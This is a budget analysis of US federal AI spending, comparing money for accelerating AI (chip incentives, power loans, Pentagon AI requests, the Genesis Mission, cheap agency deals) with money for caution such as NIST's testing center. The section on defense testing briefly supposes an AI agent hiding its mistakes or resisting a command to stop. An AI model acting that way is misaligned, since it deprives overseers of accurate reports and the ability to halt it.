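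The tax credit for chip factories has no fixed budget. In July 2025 Congress raised it from 25 to 35 percent of the investment, for factories that companies start building by the end of 2026. For a factory with $10 billion of eligible costs, the credit rises from $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion. For a large factory, the credit can exceed the grant. It reduces tax revenue and isn't part of any agency's appropriation, so a search of spending records would miss it.

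### Power plants, grids and loans

Officials often cite the large electricity needs of AI data centers when they support new power plants, but those plants supply a grid that also serves homes, factories and shops. The share attributable to AI depends on whether one counts all electricity demand or only its growth.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that data centers used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. By its figures, data centers would account for roughly a fifth to a half of the growth in electricity demand over those five years. AI accounts for only part of these shares, because data centers also store email and stream films.

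For fiscal 2026, Congress moved $5.164 billion of unspent infrastructure money to other energy programs from programs such as carbon dioxide pipelines and plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air, according to Holland & Knight. The largest part, $3.1 billion, went to small and advanced nuclear reactors, and $375 million went to the supply of grid parts. Data centers' share of the reactor money would be about $140 million based on their share of all electricity demand, or between about $0.6 billion and $1.5 billion based on their share of demand growth. The second method is fairer for new plants, but most of these reactors will open after 2028, when the shares may be different.

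The administration asked to move another $3.5 billion of infrastructure money into the grid and into plants that can run around the clock, such as coal, gas and nuclear plants. That included $750 million to replace transmission wires so that the lines can carry more power. The House committee left the proposal out of its bill, which would instead transfer $2.675 billion to reactor projects. As with the AI office, both proposals would reuse existing money.

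Loans involve much larger sums. In February 2026 the Energy Department announced $26.5 billion in loans to two subsidiaries of Southern Company, which supply power in Georgia and Alabama. The loans would support new gas plants, existing nuclear plants, batteries and power lines. Georgia has many new data centers, so AI is one reason for the borrowing, but no published figures divide the loans between data centers and other customers.

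The AI share is clearer for a $1 billion loan to Constellation in November 2025. The loan helps pay to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the plant's power for 20 years to match what its data centers use. The AI share of a $1.6 billion guarantee to the utility AEP, for about 5,000 miles of power lines in five states, is harder to determine because many kinds of customers use those lines.

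None of these companies is especially likely to default. With an illustrative 1 percent chance of default and a 40 percent loss if default occurs, the government's expected cost before fees would be $4 million for the Constellation loan and $106 million for Southern's. The companies can still benefit substantially. If the federal interest rate is one percentage point below what Southern would otherwise pay, Southern saves up to $265 million a year.

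### Land and permits

The government can also help the industry without lending or spending much. In January 2025 Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to offer federal sites for AI data centers, with developers paying the costs. Trump replaced that order in July 2025 but kept the idea of using federal sites. His Energy Department chose four of its own, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. A year later, the department's nuclear security agency selected the contractor Amentum for an AI data center and energy project at the South Carolina site, Savannah River, according to a headline in AIP's newsletter.

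Suppose the department leases a company land worth $10 million, and the company builds a $5 billion data center on it. Even if the company paid no rent, the direct federal subsidy would be about $10 million, plus the time of the officials who prepared the lease. The $5 billion is private investment and doesn't belong in a table of federal spending, but a table that showed only the $10 million would understate what the government had done.

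Faster permitting works in a similar way. Trump's July 2025 order told agencies to speed up reviews of data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of power or cost at least $500 million, along with the power plants and lines that serve them. If a faster review lets a company open a $5 billion data center a year early, a few officials have brought forward $5 billion of investment that the company would have made anyway.

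Such orders have limited effect because most data centers are on private land, where local governments decide on zoning and state regulators decide much about power. They also can't make a factory deliver gas turbines sooner. Faster reviews can shift burdens to other people, such as neighbors who breathe the exhaust from a gas plant, and these burdens don't appear in the federal budget either.

### Stargate and companies' own spending

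The most famous figure in this area, the $500 billion for Stargate, was to come from private companies and their investors. The leaders of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced the plan with Trump at the White House on 21 January 2025. They said they would invest the money in American data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Trump offered to help them get electricity, but he did not offer federal funding.

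Stargate is a private project, though the setting of its announcement made it easy to mistake for a government program. The announcement is useful evidence that the President wanted to be associated with building AI quickly, but the figure announced was planned private investment, not federal spending or money already paid.

Companies' regular capital spending is also private. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers worldwide in the year to June 2025. Companies invest this money because they expect customers to pay for AI, and most of the spending would probably go ahead without a federal grant.

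The Treasury bears a small part of the cost through the tax system. Since July 2025, companies have again been able to deduct the full price of new equipment in the first year, instead of spreading the deduction over about six tax years. At the 21 percent rate, a company that buys $1 billion of servers saves $210 million in tax in the first year. Under the ordinary schedule, it would save $42 million that year and the rest later.

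The first-year difference is $168 million, but the company will eventually pay most of that tax because it gives up deductions in later years. The better measure of the subsidy is the value of the delay to the company, which is about $17 million at an interest rate of 5 percent. On $40 billion of servers, the subsidy would be roughly $690 million. Private AI investment can therefore cost the government a considerable sum without any agency making a grant, though that sum is under 2 percent of what the companies spend on the servers.

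## Defense and civilian purchases of AI

The government also speeds up AI by buying it. Its biggest buyer, the Defense Department, requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2027 it requested $58.5 billion for AI and related command systems, but most of that money depends on a separate law. The department also changed what it counted between the two requests. Civilian agencies could get leading models for a dollar or less.

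### What the Pentagon asked for

The table shows the totals from the department's budget summaries. Joint command and control means software and networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces.

| Fiscal year | AI | Joint command and control | Autonomous and remotely operated systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | $1.4 billion | No total |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | $1.4 billion | No total |
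| 2026 | No total | No total | $13.4 billion |
| 2027 | $58.5 billion, including command and control | Included with AI | $54.0 billion |

The 2025 request was flat because a 2023 law capped defense spending, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon trims tech research funding request; AI, networking flat*. The flat request is therefore poor evidence that the department had lost interest in AI. The Department of Defense's *FY2025 Budget Request* describes the $1.8 billion as money for AI software, staff training and data management. When DefenseScoop (2024) asked which programs made up the total, officials couldn't immediately list them all.

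Any such total left out some spending on autonomy. Replicator, the Biden administration's plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, had no funding line of its own, so the armed services had to find the money in their existing programs.

Congress funds Pentagon accounts and programs, many of which include some AI, rather than voting on an AI total, so there is no enacted figure to compare with each budget request. The July 2025 tax and spending law is a partial exception because it specified amounts for some AI projects, including $450 million for AI and autonomy in naval shipbuilding and $250 million for Cyber Command's AI work.

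### When drones joined the count

The category widened with the fiscal 2026 request, in June 2025. A senior official told reporters that this was the first budget with a separate section for autonomy, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. The department requested $13.4 billion, and Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* gives the main parts:

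- **Aircraft:** $9.4 billion
- **Surface vessels:** $1.7 billion
- **Underwater systems:** $734 million
- **Ground vehicles:** $210 million

About $1.2 billion more, or about 9 percent of the total, was for software and other technology that serves several kinds of vehicle. Most of the rest was for the vehicles themselves.

The category also includes "remotely operated" systems, so a drone that a pilot steers from the ground counts toward the $13.4 billion even if it has no AI on board. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the money spread across the department's procurement and research accounts, so checking how much of it pays for AI would mean reading hundreds of documents.

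News stories that call the $13.4 billion the Pentagon's "AI budget" are wrong, because the figure includes a lot of hardware that isn't AI and leaves out AI unrelated to vehicles, such as software that summarizes intelligence reports. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) discusses AI under a separate heading and gives no amount for it. Most of the sevenfold increase from $1.8 billion in 2025 to $13.4 billion in 2026 comes from the change of category.

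### The $58.5 billion request for 2027

By the time of its next request, in April 2026, the department also called itself the Department of War. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) divides most of the $58.5 billion into four parts:

- $46.0 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of computing infrastructure
- $6.8 billion for building AI into military equipment and office work
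- $2.3 billion for Maven, which uses AI to help find and track targets, and a related network for directing weapons
- $2.2 billion for research on AI methods

The overview book's summary describes the $58.5 billion as money for AI and joint command and control, while a later chapter describes it as an investment in AI. The first description is better for comparison because the 2025 request listed the two separately, with $1.8 billion for AI and $3.2 billion for both together. The combined request therefore grew about 18 times, rather than the 32 times found by comparing $58.5 billion with the 2025 figure for AI alone.

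Nearly all of that growth comes from the AI Arsenal, which had no funding in 2025 or 2026. Without it, the request would be $12.5 billion, or about four times the 2025 figure. The administration put all of the Arsenal's 2027 funding outside the regular defense budget, in a $350 billion package of "mandatory" money. It assumed Congress would provide this money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was the second year in a row that the defense request relied on such a bill. Congress passed the first one in July 2025 but has not yet passed another, so the $46.0 billion is still only a request.

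The department calls the $46.0 billion a multi-year investment but does not say how many years it covers. Over five years, it would average $9.2 billion a year. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, described the mandatory requests as "kind of a one-time plus up".

Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* gives a much smaller figure for the same program. That figure comes from a procurement document, and the other $41.8 billion is probably mostly in research and development accounts. Both figures can be right, but adding them would count the $4.2 billion twice.

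The drone figures are even easier to add up wrongly. The department requested $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, $20.6 billion for defenses against drones, and $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance. Drone Dominance isn't a third sum, because $39.2 billion of it is part of the first figure and $14.4 billion is part of the second. The correct total is

$54.0 billion + $20.6 billion = $74.6 billion,

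which matches the $75 billion in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Most of it would go through a small office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. An office that has to spend about 240 times as much as the year before may struggle to sign good contracts in time, so actual spending could lag far behind even if Congress provides everything.

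AI is again a modest part of the drone funding. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", the software and controls that let drones work together. That is 8 percent of the funding for Drone Dominance and a third of the $13.5 billion for logistics, which includes leased sites and thousands of container platforms.

### Four agreements worth up to $200 million each

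In 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop prototypes for military and office use. It announced OpenAI's agreement in June and all four in July. Each was worth up to $200 million, for a combined maximum of $800 million.

The department's contract notice for OpenAI lists an initial obligation of only $1,999,998, or 1 percent of the ceiling. The department published no similar notice for the other three companies, and the total it has since committed under the four agreements is not known. If it committed only the same initial amount to each company, the total would be about $8 million, less than the testing center's allowance for one year.

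The companies' paths then diverged:

- **Google** supplied the first model on GenAI.mil, a platform that the department opened to its staff in December 2025.
- **xAI** was the next company that the department announced for the platform, later the same month.
- **OpenAI** joined GenAI.mil in February 2026 and agreed at the end of that month to provide models for classified networks.
- **Anthropic** already had models on classified networks, but it refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump told agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, with mixed early results in court.

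The contract ceiling is only a maximum, and it did not protect Anthropic. It also does not measure how much the military uses a model. GenAI.mil gives staff across the department access to commercial models, and the department could pay for that use under other contracts.

Anthropic's dispute also shows that even a relatively small purchase can affect safety limits. The company stood to lose at most $200 million under this agreement, a small part of its revenue, but the order covered the whole government and the supply-chain label threatened its business with other military contractors. Other AI companies could see that they might lose business too if they kept similar limits.

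### Models for a dollar

In August and September 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced deals that gave civilian agencies lower prices. OpenAI offered its business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude for $1. Google charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months.

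If each of the 24 largest agencies had accepted all four offers, the bill would have been

24 × ($1.00 + $1.00 + $0.47 + $0.42) = $69.36.

These deals are strong evidence that the administration wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly, but they would barely appear in a table of outlays. GSA withdrew Anthropic's products in February 2026, after Trump's order.

Such a deal still costs the government money, because agencies have to check the software's security, connect it to their records and train their staff. The larger cost may come later, when employees depend on a product and the low price ends. If 500,000 federal employees kept using a model at $20 a month each, the government would pay $120 million a year. The companies probably expected agencies to keep using their products at higher prices, so the prices at renewal will be better evidence of what the government is willing to spend.

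Other civilian measures aim to make buying AI easier. The Commerce Department opened a National AI Center in San Francisco in March 2026 to support exports of American AI. By July, the department also wanted the center to connect AI companies with federal agencies, according to MeriTalk. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said agencies needed a way to try new technology before starting a purchase that could take a year. None of this requires a large budget, but cutting a year-long purchase to a month could speed up adoption more than a grant would.

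### Counting AI contracts

For the Brookings Institution, Jacob Larson and colleagues (2024) tried to measure federal purchases of AI from contract records instead of budget requests. They searched for contracts with "artificial intelligence" in their descriptions and compared the year to August 2022 with the year to August 2023.

| Measure | To August 2022 | To August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential value | $355 million | $4,561 million |
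| Obligated | $261 million | $675 million |

The potential value of the contracts, in effect their combined ceilings, rose almost thirteenfold, while obligations rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Agencies had committed 74 cents per dollar of potential value in the first period but only 15 cents in the second. Nearly all of the increase in potential value came from the Defense Department, which is consistent with the department signing large, flexible contracts before it knew how much AI it wanted.

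Stanford University's 2025 AI Index used language-processing software to classify contracts from 2013 to 2023 and found AI-related contracts in the United States totaling about $5.2 billion, an average of less than $500 million a year.

Deltek, which sells market information to contractors, searched budget documents for *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* and found $20.9 billion in requests for programs related to AI and machine learning, almost 12 times the department's own figure of $1.8 billion for the same year. As with research grants, a keyword search can count a whole program because one paragraph mentions AI. Deltek also has reason to count broadly, because its customers want to know about every program that might buy something from them. The department's figure may be too low if it leaves out AI that is a small part of a larger weapon.

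Contract searches also miss AI products that officials describe as "software licenses" or "analytic support". A search limited to ordinary contracts would leave out the four 2025 deals, which were prototype agreements. The Brookings search term would not find the Navy's request, reported by The Vanguard USA, for "Super Intelligence" concepts for its next attack submarine.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has found that agencies lack good records of their AI. In 2022 it reported that the Pentagon had listed at least 685 AI projects but left out classified ones. In December 2023 it found that 15 of the 20 civilian agencies reporting AI uses had incomplete or inaccurate inventories. In July 2025 it reported that AI uses at 11 agencies had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110.

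Even a perfect inventory wouldn't show how much agencies spend on AI, because it lists what they use AI for and they don't have to report the cost of each use. A chatbot that costs $1 a year and an image-recognition system that costs $50 million can each take up one row.

### What the intelligence totals show

According to ExecutiveGov, Congress provided $78.1 billion in fiscal 2026 for the National Intelligence Program, which covers agencies such as the CIA, and $31 billion for the Military Intelligence Program, which supports operations by the armed forces. The government does not disclose how much of the combined $109.1 billion was for AI.

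A rise in the total doesn't show how much went to AI. The national program received $76.5 billion in 2024, fell to $73.3 billion in 2025 and then recovered. AI spending could have grown every year, even when the total fell, if agencies cut satellites or staff to pay for it. For 2027 the administration requested $82 billion for the national program and $50 billion for the military one. The military request would be an increase of more than 60 percent, but the increase could be for many things other than AI.

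One percent of the 2026 intelligence total would be about $1.1 billion, more than half of the $1.8 billion that the Pentagon publicly requested for AI two years earlier. No published record shows whether 1 percent is too high or too low. The intelligence totals also can't be added to the defense budget, because that budget already includes the military program and most of the national program.

Some intelligence spending on AI appears in the Pentagon's request. The department wants the AI Arsenal to serve the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces, so part of the $46.0 billion would be for intelligence. Another $2.4 billion is for "AI-enabled deterrence", and the department keeps all the details classified.

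### Frontier development or existing tools

Most defense and civilian purchases so far have paid for using AI rather than for improving the most capable models. An agency that buys ChatGPT gets a model that OpenAI has already trained for other customers. If the agency pays $1, it contributes almost nothing to the cost of developing the next model.

The four prototype agreements could help a little more, since a company might learn something from adapting its models for military planning. But a $200 million ceiling is small for these companies. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year in June 2025, so receiving the full amount in one year would have added 2 percent. The initial obligation added 0.02 percent.

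The AI Arsenal is the purchase most likely to affect frontier development. It would include a "strategic training core", where the government or its contractors could train large models on government computers. The full $46.0 billion is more than half of what Microsoft planned to spend on AI data centers in a year. A buyer of that size would give chip makers a reason to expand. In the short run, the purchase might also slow AI companies down, because the Pentagon would be competing with them for a limited supply of advanced chips.

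The four listed parts of the 2027 request therefore differ in what they accelerate. The $2.2 billion for research on AI methods most clearly supports improving AI, though the department doesn't say how much of it is for frontier models. The $9.1 billion for Maven and for building AI into equipment and office work mainly supports adoption. The $46.0 billion could serve either purpose, since the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one.

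Adoption may still matter for loss of control, because an agent with access to military logistics could do more damage than the same agent in a company's test.

### Testing inside defense programs

The Pentagon pays for some AI testing, but its summaries give no total for it. In its 2026 request, the Pentagon lists "trusted AI" as one of eight subjects that its testing budget supports, along with hypersonic weapons and electronic warfare. In its 2027 request, it promises resources to evaluate AI tools as people use them and to validate new autonomous systems.

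The stated purpose of the 2027 testing is to "expedite delivery" and help the department drop models that perform badly. Such a test might measure whether a drone recognizes a tank in fog. It would protect soldiers and civilians from some errors, but it wouldn't show whether an agent hides its mistakes or resists a command to stop. Part of the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy would also pay for testing mission controls on real drones. This testing is more relevant to loss of control, because operators need those controls to redirect a group of drones or call it back.

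The July 2025 law provided one definite amount, $124 million to improve the AI capabilities of the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the military's test ranges. The wording could mean that the center will test AI or that it will use AI to test other things. The sum is more than four times the administration's 2027 request of $27 million for the civilian testing center.

A little over five weeks before Trump signed that law, Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. He roughly halved its staff, to 46 people, and ended its contractor support. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office reviewed all kinds of weapons, so only part of the cut affects AI, but it came as the department was preparing to buy many more autonomous systems.

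## Problems in setting the two sides against each other

The $5 billion that agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission is 500 times the testing center's $10 million. The $467.8 million that Senate appropriators would allow for Genesis is about 8.5 times the $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. Both ratios are correct, and an article could use either to show how much the government prefers speed to caution. The first is about 59 times the second because the two comparisons use different definitions, years and kinds of legal commitment.

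### One ledger, three definitions

A narrow definition of caution covers only the testing center. A middle one covers all of NIST's AI work, and a broad one adds other federal work to make AI reliable or secure. For acceleration, the narrow definition covers one year of the Genesis Mission, the middle one covers civilian AI research in general, and the broad one adds military purchases, chips and power.

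| Side and definition | Entry | Amount | Year | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, narrow | Testing center | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Ceiling in the statement explaining an appropriation |
| Caution, middle | All NIST AI work, including the center | At least $55 million | Fiscal 2026 | Minimum in the same statement |
| Caution, broad | A twentieth of core federal AI research | $92 million | Fiscal 2026 | Assumed share of a budget request |
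| Caution, broad | AI at the military's test ranges | $124 million | July 2025, for several years | Appropriation |
| Acceleration, narrow | Genesis awards by the Energy and Defense departments | At least $450 million | Fiscal 2026 | Planned awards |
| Acceleration, narrow | Genesis work at three Energy Department offices | Up to $467.8 million | Fiscal 2027 | Ceiling in a Senate draft |
| Acceleration, middle | Genesis work at all agencies | Over $5 billion | Several years | Commitments, partly data and facilities |
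| Acceleration, middle | Civilian AI research | About $3.3 billion | Fiscal 2025 | Estimated spending |
| Acceleration, broad | Pentagon AI and command systems | $3.2 billion | Fiscal 2025 | Budget request |
| Acceleration, broad | Pentagon AI and command systems | $58.5 billion | Fiscal 2027, partly for later years | Budget request |
| Acceleration, broad | Chip factory incentives | $39 billion | August 2022, over five years | Appropriation |
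| Acceleration, broad | New reactor designs | $3.1 billion | January 2026 | Reallocated funds |
| Acceleration, broad | Southern Company power plants and lines | $26.5 billion | February 2026 | Loans |

The rows overlap, so adding up a column would give a meaningless total. *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the figure for civilian research. That figure is lower than the $4.2 billion in the White House's table for the same year, probably because it leaves out defense. The one-twentieth share of core research is an assumption.

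A still narrower definition of caution would count only money that Congress or an agency explicitly assigned to loss of control. The center's budget records show no such money. That is a useful finding about the records, but it rules out a comparison of scale, because the ratio of acceleration spending to caution spending would be infinite whether the government spent $1 million or $100 billion on acceleration.

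### How 1 to 500 becomes 1 to 8.5

The gap between the two ratios splits neatly into two factors:

($55 million ÷ $10 million) × ($5,000 million ÷ $467.8 million) = 5.5 × 10.7 ≈ 59.

The first factor depends on what counts as caution. Counting all of NIST's AI work instead of just the center's makes the caution side 5.5 times as large, though some of the added work helps companies sell AI and has little to do with danger.

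The second factor, 10.7, has several causes. The $5 billion covers several years and more than 15 agencies and includes data and facilities, while the Senate figure is a one-year ceiling for three offices in one department. Nobody outside the government can say how much each cause contributes without a full breakdown of the $5 billion.

Neither ratio is definitive. The first compares one office's funding for a single year with several years of funding for most of the government's AI science. The second compares enacted funding for 2026 with draft funding for 2027, and it counts all of NIST's AI work as precautionary. Comparing the center's funding with the Genesis awards that two departments planned for fiscal 2026 gives a ratio of 1 to 45, and at least both figures cover the same year.

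### Requests, ceilings and loans

Comparing funding figures with different legal forms usually makes spending to accelerate AI look larger than it is. Officials announce large requests, ceilings and loan totals for building AI, while the figure people quote for the center is an appropriation.

The $58.5 billion Pentagon request is the most important case. It is the largest figure on the acceleration side, but $46.0 billion of it depends on a reconciliation bill that Congress has not passed, so most of the money may never be appropriated. In November, Senate appropriators released a defense bill that would move nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion reconciliation package into the regular budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists missile defense, autonomous systems and munitions among the priorities that would receive funding, but reports no Senate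 money for the AI Arsenal. House appropriators had already called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, thought Congress was "out of time" to pass such a bill, according to a news summary beside Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*.

Loans can inflate a total even more. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies in defense supply chains, can draw on $200 billion of lending authority. For 2027 the Department of War requested $20.0 billion to cover the expected cost of the office's loans. Two analysts could therefore cite figures for the same program that differ tenfold, and neither figure separates out the amount that would go to AI.

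Counting proposed funding could also inflate the caution side. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for the center. Counting that sum would change the ratio from 1:500 to 1:250, although an authorization does not itself provide any money. Counting the $100 million in Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would change it to 1:50.

The remedy is to measure both sides at the same stage of the budget process and count loans at their expected cost. Obligations are the best stage to use, but the figures come out late, and NIST's latest actual figure is for fiscal 2025.

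### The same dollar counted twice

Double counting can inflate either side's total, but it more often widens the gap between them, because large building programs produce more announcements. The Pentagon's budget overview puts the AI Arsenal at $46.0 billion, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) puts it at $29.5 billion, and Defence Blog puts it at $4.2 billion.

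*Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*, an article by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti based on the budget documents, divides the request into $29.5 billion for supercomputers and AI chips, $12.3 billion for data centers, and $4.2 billion for supporting equipment such as cables and encryption devices. The breakdown is believable because the parts add up to exactly $46.0 billion and two of them match American reports. Adding the three headline figures of $46.0 billion, $29.5 billion, and $4.2 billion would count two of the parts twice and give $79.7 billion, which is 73 percent too high.

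The equivalent mistake in counting spending on caution is to add the center's $10 million to the $55 million that already includes it, which gives a total 18 percent too high. An analyst can avoid both errors by tracing each headline figure to an account and program in the budget documents and counting only the largest figure that contains the others.

### Spending that only partly serves AI

Counting chip factories and power plants in full as AI spending widens the gap, and leaving them out narrows it. It is better to calculate the gap with both a low and a high estimate of AI's share, such as a tenth and a third for the chip incentives.

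Some AI spending is hard to find because the budget doesn't label it. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that military headquarters buy most of their AI software with money from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs. The Pentagon has a separate appropriation for software, but only as a limited pilot. Suppose a headquarters has $10 million in its operations account and spends $2 million of it on an AI planning tool. The public budget may show only the $10 million. Lackey's company sells such software and would gain from the dedicated funding he wants, but his description of the accounts doesn't depend on whether Congress should provide that funding.

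This makes acceleration look smaller than it is. An analyst would need the contracts to correct for this, and even research funding is hard to track. SCSP, a technology policy group, tried to track five years of federal AI research funding and found no standardized, timely and accurate reporting of what Congress authorized and appropriated (SCSP, 2024). It said stopgap laws and irregular budget cycles make it harder to see where the money goes, especially for individual programs.

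### Work that serves both aims

A test of whether an agent stays within its permissions can prevent an accident and also persuade a cautious customer to buy the agent. Putting such work under caution narrows the gap and putting it under acceleration widens it. The choice can matter a lot when the caution side is small. If half of NIST's $55 million really served to promote American AI, moving it to the other side would give

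($467.8 million + $27.5 million) ÷ $27.5 million = 18,

so the ratio would go from 1 to 8.5 to 1 to 18. Moving the same $27.5 million would make almost no difference to the $5 billion.

An agency's stated purpose, such as NIST's emphasis on competition, is a weak guide to which side its spending belongs on, because agencies describe their work in whatever terms they think will win funding. What the staff will do is a more reliable guide. An analyst could also put mixed work in a third category and calculate the ratio twice, counting that category first on one side and then on the other.

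### Secret budgets

Classified work can bias the ratio in either direction. The Pentagon's classified $2.4 billion request for "AI-enabled deterrence" suggests that at least some large secret programs fall on the acceleration side, but the NSA and the Energy Department also test models in secret.

Secret caution spending would have to reach $440 million to change the conclusion about the center and the fiscal 2026 Genesis awards, assuming no secret acceleration spending. That is a lot for testing but small beside a combined intelligence budget of $109.1 billion, so secrecy leaves real doubt about this narrow comparison. The government could reduce the doubt by publishing one total for classified AI testing, as it does for intelligence as a whole.

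### Rules and private work outside the budget

Budgets leave out unfunded rules on both sides. They probably understate measures against dangerous AI more, because export restrictions, reporting duties and release requests make up a large part of what the government has done about it. But orders to speed up permits and adoption often come without money too. In June 2026, a few weeks after Trump ordered agencies to adopt AI faster, the White House sent Congress an $87.6 billion emergency request. Lackey points out that it included no dedicated money for the AI software those orders required. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without details.

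An analyst can list such rules beside the ledger and estimate what each one cost or saved the companies it affected, but these estimates shouldn't go into the federal totals because they aren't government spending. For example, an 18-day hold could cost a company $360 million in sales without adding that amount to what the government spent on caution.

AI companies pay for much of the research on controlling their own systems, so a federal ratio understates the country's total effort on caution. But a comparison that includes private safety work must also include private spending to build AI. CSIS puts private investment in AI at over $109 billion in 2024. If companies had spent 1 percent of that on safety, the private ratio would have been 1 to 99, a wider gap than in most fair versions of the federal ratio. The 1 percent is invented, because companies don't report their safety spending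 in a comparable form. Until they do, it is better to leave private money out of both sides.

### Testing costs less than building

A government that took both jobs equally seriously would still spend far more on building AI than on testing it. An evaluator needs skilled people, access to a model, and rented computers for a few weeks, while a data center needs land, chips, cooling and a power supply. With its full $27 million, the testing center planned to publish eight test reports in 2027. That is about $3.4 million per report, even with all of the center's other work included. A large data center can cost more than a thousand times as much as one report.

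The ratio therefore exaggerates the difference in effort, but by how much depends on what testing should be compared with. One view is that the cost of testing depends on the number of important new models, since a model needs roughly the same tests whether it runs on 10,000 chips or a million. The opposing view is that precautions should grow with the industry, because more copies of an agent in more workplaces give it more ways to fail. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) takes this second view, arguing that American spending on safety doesn't match investment in advancing AI. The first view fits tests before release and the second fits monitoring afterwards, so a budget that had to cover both would grow with the industry, but more slowly.

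An analyst can avoid the problem by comparing each program's funding with an estimate of what it needs. Obernolte thought the center needed closer to $100 million a year, so its 2026 allowance was about a tenth of his estimate. Funding for acceleration also falls short by this standard. In 2021 a commission that Congress had created to study AI and national security recommended $16 billion for civilian AI research in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS. The actual figure was $3.3 billion, about a fifth of that. Both estimates came from people who wanted more money for the programs, so they are probably high.

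### What remains after the corrections

The table below makes the corrections possible with public figures. It spreads multi-year money over five years, includes only AI's estimated share of chip and reactor funding, and counts loans at their expected cost, which is too small to show. For the Pentagon, it uses the 2025 request because most of the 2027 request may never be funded.

| Definition | Caution per year | Acceleration per year | Ratio |
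|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $10 million | $450 million | 1 to 45 |
| Middle | $55 million | $3.3 billion | 1 to 60 |
| Broad | $172 million | $7.4 to $9.5 billion | 1 to 43, up to 1 to 55 |

The broad caution figure includes $55 million for NIST, $92 million in assumed research spending and a fifth of the $124 million for test ranges. The broad acceleration figure includes $3.3 billion for civilian research, $3.2 billion from the Pentagon and between $0.9 billion and $3.0 billion for chips and reactors.

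The agreement between the rows on a ratio of about 1 to 50 is partly luck and does not establish the real ratio. The broad ratio assumes that a twentieth of core research concerns security and control. It could be as low as 1 to 17 if that share were a fifth, or as high as 1 to 96 if it were a hundredth. If Congress gave the Pentagon everything it requested for 2027, the ratio would be 1 to 150 or more, even with the AI Arsenal spread over five years.

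The results are far more extreme when one side is defined broadly and the other narrowly. The ratio of caution to acceleration is 1 to 2.6 when caution is defined broadly and acceleration narrowly, and up to 1 to 946 when caution is defined narrowly and acceleration broadly. A ratio near either end may mean that the writer defined one side more broadly than the other.

### Staff, growth, granted requests and legal force

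Even a perfect dollar ratio would not measure effort, because a government can also assign scarce experts to a problem, devote a president's time to it or antagonize a powerful company over it. The ratio doesn't measure effect either, since a $2 million test that stops a dangerous release could matter more than a $2 billion data center, while an unread $2 million report matters less.

**Staff** is a better measure of effort for testing, since Kratsios gave recruitment as the main reason the center needed more resources. NIST expected its whole AI program to have the equivalent of 82 full-time staff in fiscal 2026. Acceleration has no matching count, but data centers need few permanent workers. If the AI Arsenal became nine large data centers with 200 staff each, the ratio of NIST's AI staff to the Arsenal's would be 1 to 22, while the ratio of NIST's AI appropriation to the Arsenal's cost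 would be about 1 to 820. However, a staff count leaves out contractors and treats a security guard and a specialist in cyber offense as equals.

**Growth** can favor either side, depending on the starting point. The center's yearly allowance has not grown since 2024, while Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* shows the Defense Department's AI contracts doubling from 657 in 2024 to 1,319 in 2026. But the 2027 request would have raised the center's budget by 145 percent from NIST's planning base, which would make it one of the government's fastest-growing AI offices. The AI Arsenal started from nothing, so it has no growth rate. Small programs can double with little added money, and a count of contracts gives a $300,000 contract the same weight as one worth $300 million.

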